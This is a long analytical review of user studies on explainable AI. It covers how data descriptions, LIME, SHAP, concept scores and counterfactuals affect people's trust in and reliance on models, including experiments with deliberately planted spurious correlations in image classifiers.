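The advantage does not apply to everything in such an explanation. A file can show how many women it covers, but not whether they are typical of the women who will use the system, or whether a nurse measured their blood pressure properly. Those claims need outside evidence, as did the diagnoses that coders had left out of MIMIC-III. The EXMOS quality score is even less certain, because it can give equal weight to problems such as outliers, skewed values and an imbalance between diabetic and healthy patients. Anyone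 can repeat the calculation, but nothing in the file shows whether these problems are equally serious. One participant in the 2025 experiment nevertheless told Bhattacharya and colleagues that the score gave "more confidence to trust the predictions".

Checking also requires access to the data, which ordinary users rarely have. Anik and Bunt's participants could not have checked anything, because the systems were imaginary. One participant said of the explanations, "they are trying to tell the truth", although the researchers had adapted them from descriptions of real datasets, altering some details to create warning signs and inventing others to fill gaps.

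### From the data to what the model learned

Even a completely accurate description of the training data doesn't show what the model learned. One of Anik and Bunt's experts noticed that most of the applicants in the admissions data were from Canada and concluded that the model would favour Canadians. The researchers considered this dataset relatively balanced, along with one other in the study. The model might favour Canadians, but if grades predict success equally well for everyone, a model trained mostly on Canadians could judge Indian applicants just as accurately. A dataset with equal numbers of both could still produce an unfair model if the admissions officers who made the original decisions were prejudiced. Finding out would require testing the model on applicants from both countries, but the study had no model to test.

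Of the 27 participants, 21 found the explanations at least somewhat helpful for judging fairness, but six thought they were not enough. Three of the six, all experts, wanted to know which factors influenced the decisions. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, therefore suggest combining descriptions of the data with explanations of the decision process. EXMOS later tested a version of this idea, and its combined dashboard did best. This fits how the nurse used both kinds of panel, one to find a fault and the other to judge whether it mattered. However, the combined group also had more information, so the result may not depend on this particular combination.

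If the nurse retrains the model without the zeros and accuracy changes by more than chance would produce, she has evidence that those records affected the model. She still doesn't know which patients' predictions changed or why. The training-point rankings that Nguyen and colleagues discussed with practitioners aim to give that kind of detail.

### Trust in documentation for its own sake

Five of the 27 participants trusted the systems more just because explanations existed, which they took as a sign that the organisation was being open. Another participant praised the openness but pointed out that a system's specifications can be bad even if the organisation is honest about them.

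Anik and Bunt cannot say how much trust the documentation itself created, because they had no group without explanations. They left out such a group because earlier research had found that people respond positively to having explanations, and Bhattacharya and colleagues give a similar reason in *EXMOS*. But if people respond positively to any explanation, a comparison group is even more necessary.

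Other experiments have varied individual statements about the data. *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) found that signs of high-quality labelling made the training data seem more credible, which increased trust. This effect disappeared when the system showed racial bias. According to Penn State, Sundar's university, people who perceived bias trusted the system less but were no less keen to use it. In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that people expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more when they saw signs that the training data or the people who labelled them were racially diverse. A developer could therefore gain trust by mentioning diversity before anyone had tested whether the system treats racial groups equally.

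People can also fail to react to a serious fault in the data. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, ran three experiments with 769 people and a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. In some versions, the happy faces in the training data were white and the sad ones Black. Most participants did not report any bias. Black participants were more likely to report it, mainly when the sad faces were Black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, participants who saw the system perform worse for one race relied on that performance and ignored the training data.

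This seems to contradict Anik and Bunt's study, in which 12 participants said the demographic figures gave them a clear picture of possible biases. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues' explanation left people more to work out. Anik and Bunt provided bar charts of gender and race and listed known problems under a separate heading. Chen and colleagues' participants saw example photographs and had to notice for themselves that race and emotion were correlated. They also had to report whether the system treated racial groups equally, so someone who noticed the correlation but did not realise that a model would learn it could still have said the system treated the groups equally.

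## Experiments on trust ratings and on decisions made with a model

Anik and Bunt's participants said how much they would trust four imaginary systems, which they could not use. Researchers with a working model can also record whether people follow its predictions and whether they are right to do so, but many collect only trust ratings.

### Understanding a model's worst mistakes

Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer, forecasts its sales with simple models. It was interested in more complex ones, but its analysts would have struggled to explain a forecast that turned out badly wrong. In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, Lučić (2022) developed a method for explaining such mistakes and tested how it affected people's attitudes to the model.

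The test model predicted the monthly sales of individual stores from 45 features. Lučić called an error large if

error > Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁)

where a quarter of all errors are smaller than Q₁ and three quarters are smaller than Q₃. About 4% of the predictions had errors this large.

To explain why the forecast for a store was wrong, a program takes the five features that LIME ranks highest for that store. It replaces their values, one at a time, with random values that are common among well-predicted stores, and runs the model again. It keeps the altered versions whose forecasts are close enough to the real sales, and uses them to calculate a "reasonable range" for each feature. In one example, the store's staff had contracts for 9,628 hours, while the reasonable range was 4,140 to 6,565, and its floor area was also above the range. A manager could conclude that the forecast was wrong because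 the store was unusually large.

LIME alone would not have revealed this, because it picked almost the same features for large errors as for good forecasts. People at the retailer who tried an early version of the study with LIME explanations could not make sense of the questions about errors.

The 75 participants included data scientists, human resources staff and executives from the retailer, and researchers from the University of Amsterdam. Everyone saw a graph of predicted and actual sales and rated four statements about the model. Then 44 participants worked through examples with explanations, while 31 saw the same kind of examples without explanations. Everyone then rated the statements again. The people who had seen explanations agreed significantly more that they understood why the model made large errors. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the model,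 would support using it, or thought its outputs were mostly reasonable.

This reaction seems sensible, since the graph had already shown everyone how accurate the model was, and explaining its mistakes did not make it more accurate. But a study of this size could easily have missed a modest change in trust. Lučić also recruited the explanation group before the comparison group, so participants were not randomly assigned. No group saw a rival explanation, so any plausible account of the errors might have improved understanding as much.

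That gain was also only self-reported. In a more objective test, 84% of the explanation group could tell from the explanation whether a prediction would have a large error, in each of two examples. This shows that they could read the ranges as intended, but the ranges are a poor guide to errors. In the test data, all five values were outside their ranges for 48% of the large errors and for 24% of the reasonable predictions. Among 1,000 predictions, about 40 would have large errors, and 19 of those would have all five values outside their ranges, as would 230 of the 960 reasonable predictions. Anyone who took this as the sign of a large error would therefore be wrong more than nine times out of ten. Some participants who felt they now understood the errors had probably learned a rule that works much less well than it did in the examples.

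### Explaining how confident a model is

Many systems display a confidence score next to each prediction. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, explained the score itself by showing how it would change if something about the case were different. Their models chose between two classes, and they defined confidence as

U(x) = |2P(x) − 1|

where P(x) is the probability the model gives to one of the classes. If it gives a person a 79% chance of earning less than $50,000, its confidence is 58%. One of their examples is a 63-year-old service worker for whom the confidence is 57.8%. If the same person were a manager, the model would still predict a low income, but with a confidence of only 30.1%.

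They ran two experiments with 90 online workers each, one using a model that predicted incomes and the other a model that predicted whether employees would leave their company. A third saw such alternatives in a table, a third saw a graph, and a third saw no explanation. Everyone answered ten questions about which of three people the model would be most confident about, then rated their trust in the model on a ten-point scale. In both experiments, people who saw either kind of explanation answered more questions correctly and reported more trust than people who saw none.

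The evidence on trust is weaker for the table than for the graph. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives the size of each difference. In the income experiment, the table's effect on trust was 0.21 on a scale where 1 would mean that everyone in one group gave higher ratings than everyone in the other. The reported p-value is below 0.001, but with 30 people in each group, an effect of 0.21 should give a p-value of about 0.16, which is not significant. The reported value would make sense if the test had counted each person's eight ratings as separate observations. That would make the result look more certain than it is, because people who give one high rating tend to give others. The graph's effects, 0.51 and 0.43, are large enough to be significant either way.

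It is also unclear why participants trusted the model more. The explanations were faithful, since a program calculated them by changing the input and running the model again. But they showed only how confident the model was, and participants never learned whether its predictions were correct. A model can be wrong about both the service worker and the manager, yet more confident about the service worker. Le and colleagues' explanations therefore gave participants little reason to trust the model more.

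Some participants also misread the explanations. In the employee experiment, several categories, such as job level, appeared as numbers. Le and colleagues classified 41 wrong answers from the table group to questions about these categories, and 39 came from people who assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number, although it did not. The comparison group saw only each person's details and the predicted class, so it had little to base an answer on. The other groups scored higher, which shows that the explanations contained useful information about the confidence scores. Le and colleagues left it to later studies to test whether this information improves decisions.

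### Two favourable studies from 2025

For *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) built a game in which people review loan applications with recommendations from two models. One was right about 90% of the time and the other about 65%, because Sunny had randomised 40% of the outcomes in the second model's training data. The average trust rating was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with a list of important features, 3.87 with more detailed explanations and 4.22 with explanations that people could question interactively.

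These averages come from 15 people divided among four conditions, so each condition had about four. If one of four people gives a 5 instead of a 3, the group's average rises by half a point. Sunny states that the sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but that would take well over a hundred people. The paper also gives the number of loan applications as 5 in one place and 15 in another, and describes the rating scale as running from 1 to 7 although it had five options.

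Sunny observed that participants accepted the bad model more readily if they could follow its reasoning or challenge it. Sunny connects this with fairness, since people often treated a decision they could understand as a fair one. This would worry a bank, because a model that is wrong about a third of the time should lose people's trust when they look into it. The game recorded every decision, but Sunny reports only the ratings, which don't show whether these participants also approved more bad loans.

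*MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations written by a language model. A user asks a question such as why a 60-year-old woman is likely to have diabetes. One language model identifies the kind of explanation needed, a conventional method such as SHAP generates it, and another language model puts it into prose. Twenty students and researchers each judged 15 of these answers about the same diabetes data that the EXMOS project used. The paper reports that over 90% of participants agreed that the system had helped them build trust in the AI.

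The paper's "overall positive" figure of 67% counts neutral answers as positive and is an average over nine statements, five of which express curiosity. The most popular statement, at 93%, was "I want to know more about what the AI did", which a person confused by the explanations could easily agree with. The other four statements are closer to trust and average 48%. Only 33% of respondents were neutral or better about the statement that they were confident in the system and felt that it worked well, and the figure was the same for liking to use it for decisions. The percentages are all multiples of a fifteenth, so probably only 15 of the 20 participants answered these questions.

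The study had no comparison group, but unlike most rating studies, it measured how well the written answers agreed with the results they were meant to summarise. An automatic check scored this agreement at only 25%, yet Chari and colleagues describe the answers as accurate. The check may be too strict, but if it is roughly right, participants read many answers that misreported what SHAP and the other methods had found. For each type of explanation, at least 90% of respondents still gave a neutral or better rating. Chari and colleagues did not compare the ratings of well-supported and poorly supported answers, which would have shown whether participants could tell them apart.

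### Do explanations improve decisions?

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues counted correct decisions in a 2021 experiment (*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*). They showed 300 online workers short descriptions of real people. Half judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other half judged whether someone had a high income. Within each half, one group had no help, one saw a model's prediction, and one saw the prediction with an explanation. Each person made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

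The explanations were rules whose conditions are enough to determine a prediction. For the bank's loan model, a rule might be "postcode in this district and no stated income, therefore default". The rule is a good explanation if changing the applicant's other details hardly ever changes the prediction.

On the income task, people who saw predictions were significantly more accurate than people without help. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy further (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither the predictions nor the explanations made a significant difference. People without help were right 63.7% of the time and the model about 69%, so people had little to gain from following the model.

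On the income task, people who saw explanations did much better than people who had no help. Without the third group, which saw only predictions, this difference would have seemed to show that the explanations helped. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so explanations may still have a small benefit over predictions alone that it missed.

Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but those who saw explanations were no better at telling which were wrong. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, only 14 made more correct decisions than the model did on the same cases, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanation. These are far too few people to conclude that explanations did harm, but there is no sign here that explanations helped people correct the model.

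Alufaisan and colleagues also asked people how they had made their decisions. Of the people who had seen predictions and gave a usable answer, 80 mentioned only the descriptions, 39 mentioned both the descriptions and the model, and 16 said they had mainly followed the model. Yet people's accuracy depended strongly on how accurate the model was on the 50 cases they received, so many of those who did not mention the model had probably relied on it. This is a good reason to doubt questionnaires about reliance, because people may not notice how much they rely on a model or may not want to admit it.

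### What makes people change their minds

When someone agrees with a prediction, it is often impossible to tell whether it persuaded them or they would have made the same choice anyway. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, avoided this problem by asking for two decisions. Participants first looked at the records of 15 Portuguese university students and predicted who would drop out. They then saw the system's suggestion, with or without an explanation, and made a final decision. The system was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

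The analysis covers 283 people. Their first choices were correct 65.5% of the time and their final choices 72.3% of the time, so the suggestions helped. But the system alone was right 73% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion.

Most participants did not read the explanations closely. The researchers hid an instruction in one of the longer explanations, asking people to choose the wrong answer to show that they were paying attention. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. In that case the system agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, people took about half as long to make their final decision when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people look at explanations mainly when a suggestion surprises them. This is discouraging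 for developers who hope that users will notice when a model is right for a bad reason, because in those cases the prediction agrees with the user and only the explanation reveals the problem.

When the system disagreed with them, people changed their minds 43% of the time. Explanations written as a paragraph were the most persuasive. For people with no experience of AI, the odds of changing their minds were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. For people with experience, the same estimates imply that the odds were less than twice as high with text as without.

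Following the system's suggestion helps only if the suggestion is right. Across all participants, people switched in 48% of the cases where they had been wrong and the system was right, and in 34% of the cases where they had been right and the system was wrong. For people without AI experience who were given text explanations, those rates were 76.7% and 73.3%. The text made them follow the system much more often but hardly helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

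Spillner and colleagues designed the study to answer other questions and did not test this breakdown statistically. The types of explanation also differed in how they were produced, as well as in format. The first round, which included the group without explanations and a group that saw highlighted data, used no model. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance and then found features that fitted them. The text explanations came from a second round, which used SHAP and a real but deliberately weakened model. Part of the difference between text and no explanation could therefore come from differences between the two rounds.

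### How researchers calculate appropriate reliance

With two decisions per case, researchers can calculate appropriate reliance from the cases in which a person first disagrees with the model. If there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right in each of these cases, and two fractions describe what the person does:

good advice taken = switches to the model's correct answer / all cases where the person was wrong and the model right

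bad advice refused = correct first answers kept / all cases where the person was right and the model wrong

Ideally both rates would be 100%. The table shows an imaginary trial at the bank. Loan officers first predict for themselves whether an applicant will default, and in 100 cases their prediction differs from the model's. The model is right in 60 of them. The rates in the first column are close to the overall averages that Spillner and colleagues found, and those in the second are close to their rates for text explanations and people without AI experience. The trust ratings are invented.

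| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Good advice taken | 29 of 60 (48%) | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Bad advice refused | 26 of 40 (65%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Correct final decisions | 55 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

With the explanations, the officers correctly overrule the model in 11 cases instead of 26. They make more correct decisions only because the model happens to be right more often than they are in these cases. If they had followed it every time, they would have made 60 correct decisions. A developer who looked only at the ratings and the small rise in correct decisions would wrongly conclude that the explanations had worked.

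Suppose the bank now uses the same explanations with a worse model, which is right in only 40 of the 100 disagreements. If the officers behave as before, they make about 58 correct decisions without explanations but only 47 with them. If researchers report only overall accuracy, a persuasive explanation can therefore look helpful just because they chose a good model.

A better sign that an explanation is informative is that people switch much more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. In the table, the difference is 13 percentage points without explanations (48% against 35%) and only 4 points with them (77% against 73%). An explanation that only makes people more compliant raises both rates, while one that helps them recognise mistakes raises the first rate or lowers the second.

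The calculation requires people to commit to an answer before they see the prediction, which can itself change what they do. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. Reliance might therefore be higher in a hospital where doctors see the model's prediction immediately than in such an experiment.

### When explanations have helped

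According to the literature review by Alufaisan and colleagues, people decided better with explanations than with predictions alone in two studies. Participants judged the fat content of meals from photographs in Buçinca and colleagues (2020) and looked for fake hotel reviews in Lai and Tan (2019). Green and Chen (2019) found no such benefit when people estimated the risks of loans and of reoffending. Two other studies, one about property prices and the other about incomes, found signs of worse decisions with explanations.

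Alufaisan and colleagues had suspected that explanations helped in the two successful studies because the tasks were simpler. Both studies asked people to choose between two answers, and most of the others did not. The team's own experiment also used a simple choice but found no benefit, which counts against this idea. They now suggest that explanations may help only when the data are highly intuitive. This is plausible. If a program highlights the cheese in a photograph of a meal, a person can see whether it is there and knows that cheese is fatty. If it gives someone's marital status as a reason for predicting a high income, most people have no good way of judging how much weight that deserves. But none of these studies varied only how intuitive the data were. The six studies also differ in their tasks, models and explanations, so they cannot show whether intuitiveness explains the results.

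Another approach is to change when and how people see the model's advice. According to Spillner and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary explanations with three designs that push people to think before accepting a suggestion, including one that made them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than the ordinary explanations did. Participants liked them less, however, so a developer who chose a design by asking users which they preferred would probably have picked one that protected users less from the model's mistakes.

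Such designs can also make people too quick to reject advice. Spillner's participants all had to decide for themselves first, and they rejected the system's suggestion in about half of the cases where it could have corrected them. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A bank may prefer officers who miss some good advice if each bad loan is expensive, while a hospital screening for a dangerous but treatable disease may want doctors to accept more false alarms.

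Explanations can therefore help, with better results on particular tasks and with designs that make people think.

### How many studies there are

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A paper counted if its title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word like "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". Of these, 253 also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people read each of the 253 papers. They excluded 16 as off topic and another 109 that had no human evaluation, which left 128.

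Whether a study could be counted therefore depended largely on the wording of its abstract. The studies by Alufaisan, Le, Spillner, Sunny and Chari and their colleagues all tested explanations with people, but none of their abstracts would have matched the second search. Chari and colleagues write about "user studies", and Alufaisan and colleagues about "human decision accuracy". The studies by Le and Spillner and their colleagues would not have been among the 18,254 either, because their abstracts never use a phrase like "explainable AI".

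Five studies are too few to estimate how many others the search missed. Suh and colleagues argue that even if the true number were ten times as high, only 7% of the papers would have tested their explanations with people. But the earlier review found user studies in about 20% of papers, which suggests the count could be off by more than a factor of ten. That review covered 300 papers from leading conferences, where reviewers may demand more evidence, so the true share for the whole field is probably between the two figures.

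A more complete search would also not improve the studies themselves. Of the 128 papers, 13 do not report how many people took part and three give only an approximate number. Some researchers asked participants to compare their new explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical mistakes. Suh and colleagues also counted every kind of human evaluation, including those that only collected opinions. The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis found are a better guide to how much evidence there is on the narrower question of appropriate reliance.

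## Experiments with a fault planted in the model

The reliance experiments tested whether people overrule wrong predictions. With a planted fault, researchers can also test whether people notice when a model is right for a bad reason. Kaur and colleagues planted faults in a table of census records and left the models to learn them. Other researchers first made sure that a model relied on the fault, then asked people to judge the model.

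### How LIME explains a single prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME and tested it on a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. LIME runs a model many times on altered copies of one input and measures how the output changes, without looking inside the model.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a wolf. LIME divides the photograph into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the classifier's answer for each copy. It then looks for a simple formula g that gives nearly the same answers, by minimising

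Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ lists the patches still visible in it, and f(z) is the classifier's probability of "wolf" for that copy. The weight π(z) is largest for the copies most like the original photograph. The formula g adds up one number for each visible patch, and LIME limits how many patches g may use so that a person can read the result.

If hiding the snow lowers the probability by about 70 percentage points, whichever other patches are hidden, and hiding the animal's face lowers it by 3, the snow gets 0.70 and the face 0.03. The user sees the snow, with the rest of the picture in grey.

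The formula holds only for pictures close to the original, and LIME can miss some reasons. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". The tint covers every patch, so no list of visible and hidden patches can express it. To test LIME's faithfulness, they trained simple models that used at most ten words to classify any one product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

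### Choosing between two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues based two of their three human tests on a fault already in a well-known dataset of newsgroup posts. The task was to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are about atheism. A classifier trained on these posts got 94.0% of the test posts right, but only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages on the same subjects. After the researchers removed many such words and retrained it, it scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy on the test posts would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

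Online workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for at most six posts, then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. They were good at picking the better classifier, especially when LIME had produced the explanations and a program had chosen a varied set of posts.

In the other test, workers crossed out words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the worse classifier without them. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

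These are good results for people with no training in machine learning, but the task suited them. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. The workers choosing between classifiers also knew that one of the two had to be better, whereas a developer with a single model doesn't know whether it has a fault.

### A wolf classifier that relied on snow

Ribeiro and colleagues planted a fault in a classifier by training it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf but no husky was in snow. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

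Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

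| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The same students answered before and after seeing the explanations, with no separate control group. Some might have spotted the snow on a second look at the photographs, or taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. I would be surprised if this accounted for all 13 extra students, but a control group that looked twice without explanations would have shown whether it did.

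A more serious gap is that the students judged only a bad classifier. A student who became suspicious of any classifier after seeing an explanation would therefore have given the right answer. Most of the students (17 of 27) distrusted the classifier before they saw an explanation.

### Tying a tag, a stripe or a blur to one class

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared faulty models with normal ones. They imagined an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the images, and they asked whether an explanation could alert her.

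The researchers used knee X-rays, photographs of ten dog breeds, and hand X-rays, from which a model predicts a child's stage of development. They planted three spurious signals: a small text tag, a striped pattern, and a blur over the background. For each faulty model, they tied one signal to one class. For example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto every hand X-ray in the training set from the class "pre-puberty" and onto no others, then trained the model in the usual way.

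A model trained like this could still ignore the tag and look at the bones, so Adebayo and colleagues measured how much each model relied on the signal. Their spurious score for a signal and its class j is

score = P(model predicts j once the signal is added | model predicted another class before)

Suppose a model classifies 200 hand X-rays as something other than pre-puberty. If the researchers paste the tag onto all of them, run the model again, and 180 of the predictions change to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class, so they knew which models were faulty before anyone looked at an explanation.

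### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues tested four feature attribution methods, each producing a map of the important pixels. The simplest, the gradient, scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would alter the model's output. Guided backpropagation is a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network.

They compared maps using a standard index of visual similarity that reaches 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. Two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays.

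| Maps compared | Tag, gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Known signal*: faulty model's map and a map of the signal alone, for pictures with the signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| *Unknown signal*: faulty and normal models' maps, for pictures without the signal | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| *False alarm*: normal and faulty models' maps, for pictures with the signal | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

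A high value is good in the first row and bad in the other two. The maps marked the tag when it was in the picture and the model relied on it, and Adebayo and colleagues found much the same for the stripes. The maps mostly failed to mark the blur.

The false alarms are more worrying. When the researchers showed a tagged X-ray to a normal model, which did not use the tag, the gradient map had a similarity of 0.56 to a map of the tag alone, compared with 0.65 for the faulty model. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned little about whether her model used it. Guided backpropagation was the best method at marking a known tag and also the most prone to false alarms. Earlier work that Adebayo and colleagues cite suggests that this is because maps from methods of this type hardly depend on what the upper layers of a network have learned, so they can highlight a conspicuous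 tag whether or not the model uses it.

I find the figures for unknown signals harder to interpret than Adebayo and colleagues do. A high value means the faulty model's maps look normal, so they would not alert the engineer. But the gradient's 0.37 is only weak similarity on their scale, so its maps did look different. The engineer, however, has no second model to compare them with, and a map of an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight a tag. Two normal models trained from different random starting points might also produce different maps. Without a figure for such a pair, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the fault.

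Adebayo and colleagues tested the concept-based method that Kim and colleagues had proposed. When they used the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores showed that the faulty model depended on it, and the normal model gave no false alarm. The method did not detect the blur even when they used the blur as a concept. To represent a user who doesn't know what the signal is, they compared the two models' scores on six parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist. They found no significant difference, so the engineer would have had to think of testing for the tag herself. They also tried a program that cuts pictures into segments and proposes concepts automatically, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

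Training-point rankings worked if the test picture contained the signal, because training pictures with the same signal then filled the top of the list. One way to check such a ranking is to measure what share of the top examples belong to the same class as the test picture. However, this share rose in the faulty models because all the training pictures with the signal were in one class, so an engineer who used it to judge quality would have preferred the faulty model.

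### The study with 200 people

These measures show what the explanations contain, but not what people do with them. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw pixel maps from SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture), concept scores, rankings of training points, or predictions alone. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

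| Median recommendation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** |
| Training-point rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who both received a warning and saw concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale. People who received the warning but saw only predictions gave it a 4.

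Adebayo and colleagues did not test why the concept scores worked better, but a likely reason is how the methods present their results. A concept score is a number next to a name, so someone who has heard that the model may rely on a tag can look for "tag" and see whether the score is high. A pixel map gives no names, so the person has to decide whether the bright area is the tag or the dog's ear beside it, and whether it is bright enough to matter. With a training-point ranking, the person has to work out what a row of dog pictures has in common. The concept scores also gave fewer false alarms in the tests without people, so there was less to confuse someone judging a normal model.

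However, somebody has to suspect the tag and collect pictures of it before the method can produce a score for it. The concept scores helped people confirm a suspicion that the researchers had supplied.

The paper's results are slightly more favorable to explanations than its title suggests. Among people who received no warning, those who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores rated the faulty model 3 and the normal model 4, while those who saw only predictions rated both 4. The explanations evidently made some people hesitate. Training-point rankings lowered the ratings of both models equally, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the two apart.

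### Why LIME seemed to work and later explanations did not

In the wolf experiment, 25 of 27 people named the fault after seeing explanations. In the dog-breed experiment, people who had received no warning never clearly rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues attribute such conflicts to what people know beforehand, because explanations can confirm a signal that people already suspect but are poor at revealing one they don't expect. The details of the two experiments support this, though two other differences between them matter.

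Snow is easy to see and name, unlike a slight blur in the background. The pixel maps also did not mark the blur, so even an attentive person had little chance of noticing it. LIME would probably have had the same difficulty with a blur as with sepia. However, visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because the tag and the stripes were also easy to see.

Twelve of the 27 students had also named snow as a possible cue before they saw LIME's explanations. Being asked how the classifier told the animals apart encouraged them all to think of a shortcut, and they had studied machine learning, where people learn to expect shortcuts.

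The choice of pictures probably helped most. Ribeiro and colleagues included a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, the two cases in which the classifier's rule gives the wrong answer. An engineer who does not know about the fault has no reason to choose such cases. If one X-ray in 50 has a hospital tag and she looks at explanations for 20 random ones, she has a 67% chance of never seeing a tag. Even if she does see one, she needs an explanation for the class associated with the tag, as Adebayo and colleagues advise. A map of why the model did *not* predict arthritis might not highlight the tag.

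The dermatologist who found artifacts in photographs of skin had no warning either, but the researchers' software had already gathered the photographs in which the highlighting fell outside the lesion. Sorting the examples may therefore partly substitute for a prior suspicion.

The two teams also defined success differently: Ribeiro and colleagues looked for a drop in trust, while Adebayo and colleagues looked for rejection of the model. Judged by a drop in trust, the pixel maps and concept scores had some success even without a warning. Because the students never saw a good classifier, nobody knows whether LIME would have made them distrust a good one too.

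### Invented animals and a known rule

People know a lot about dogs and snow, so it is difficult to tell whether they learned something from an explanation or guessed it. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) avoided this problem by inventing two animals. Each consists of eight blocks, four in a row for the spine and two at each end for the arms. "Peaky" has one pair of arms further in, and "Stretchy" has both pairs further out. The software can also make colour or rotation depend on the type of animal, so that a classifier learns to use them.

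Schuessler and colleagues planted both of these biases and recruited 30 people online, all with an academic degree. Participants saw a grid of 150 pictures sorted by the classifier's score, with no other explanation, and judged six statements about which features the classifier used. 83% correctly said that it used the position of the arms, but only 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. The statements named the possible features, so the share who would have noticed the biases unaided is probably lower. The study was meant to set a baseline. To improve on sorted pictures, a new explanation method should help more than half of people find these faults. The study did not compare any such method with the grid.

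Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, removed more of the guesswork by telling participants the correct rule. They showed 17 undergraduates a machine that was learning to classify pictures of nine black or white squares. A picture was positive if both top corners were white. The students watched three sessions of five rounds each. The machine gave the same answers in every session, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two, and only the explanations differed. One session had no explanations. In another, the explanations marked the two top corners from the fourth round on, and in the third they never settled on the right squares.

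| Share who answered yes | No explanations | Explanations reach the right rule | Explanations never reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine learned to classify correctly | 65% | 77% | 29% |
| The machine learned the correct rule | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| I would like to check it on ten more pictures | 82% | 71% | 41% |

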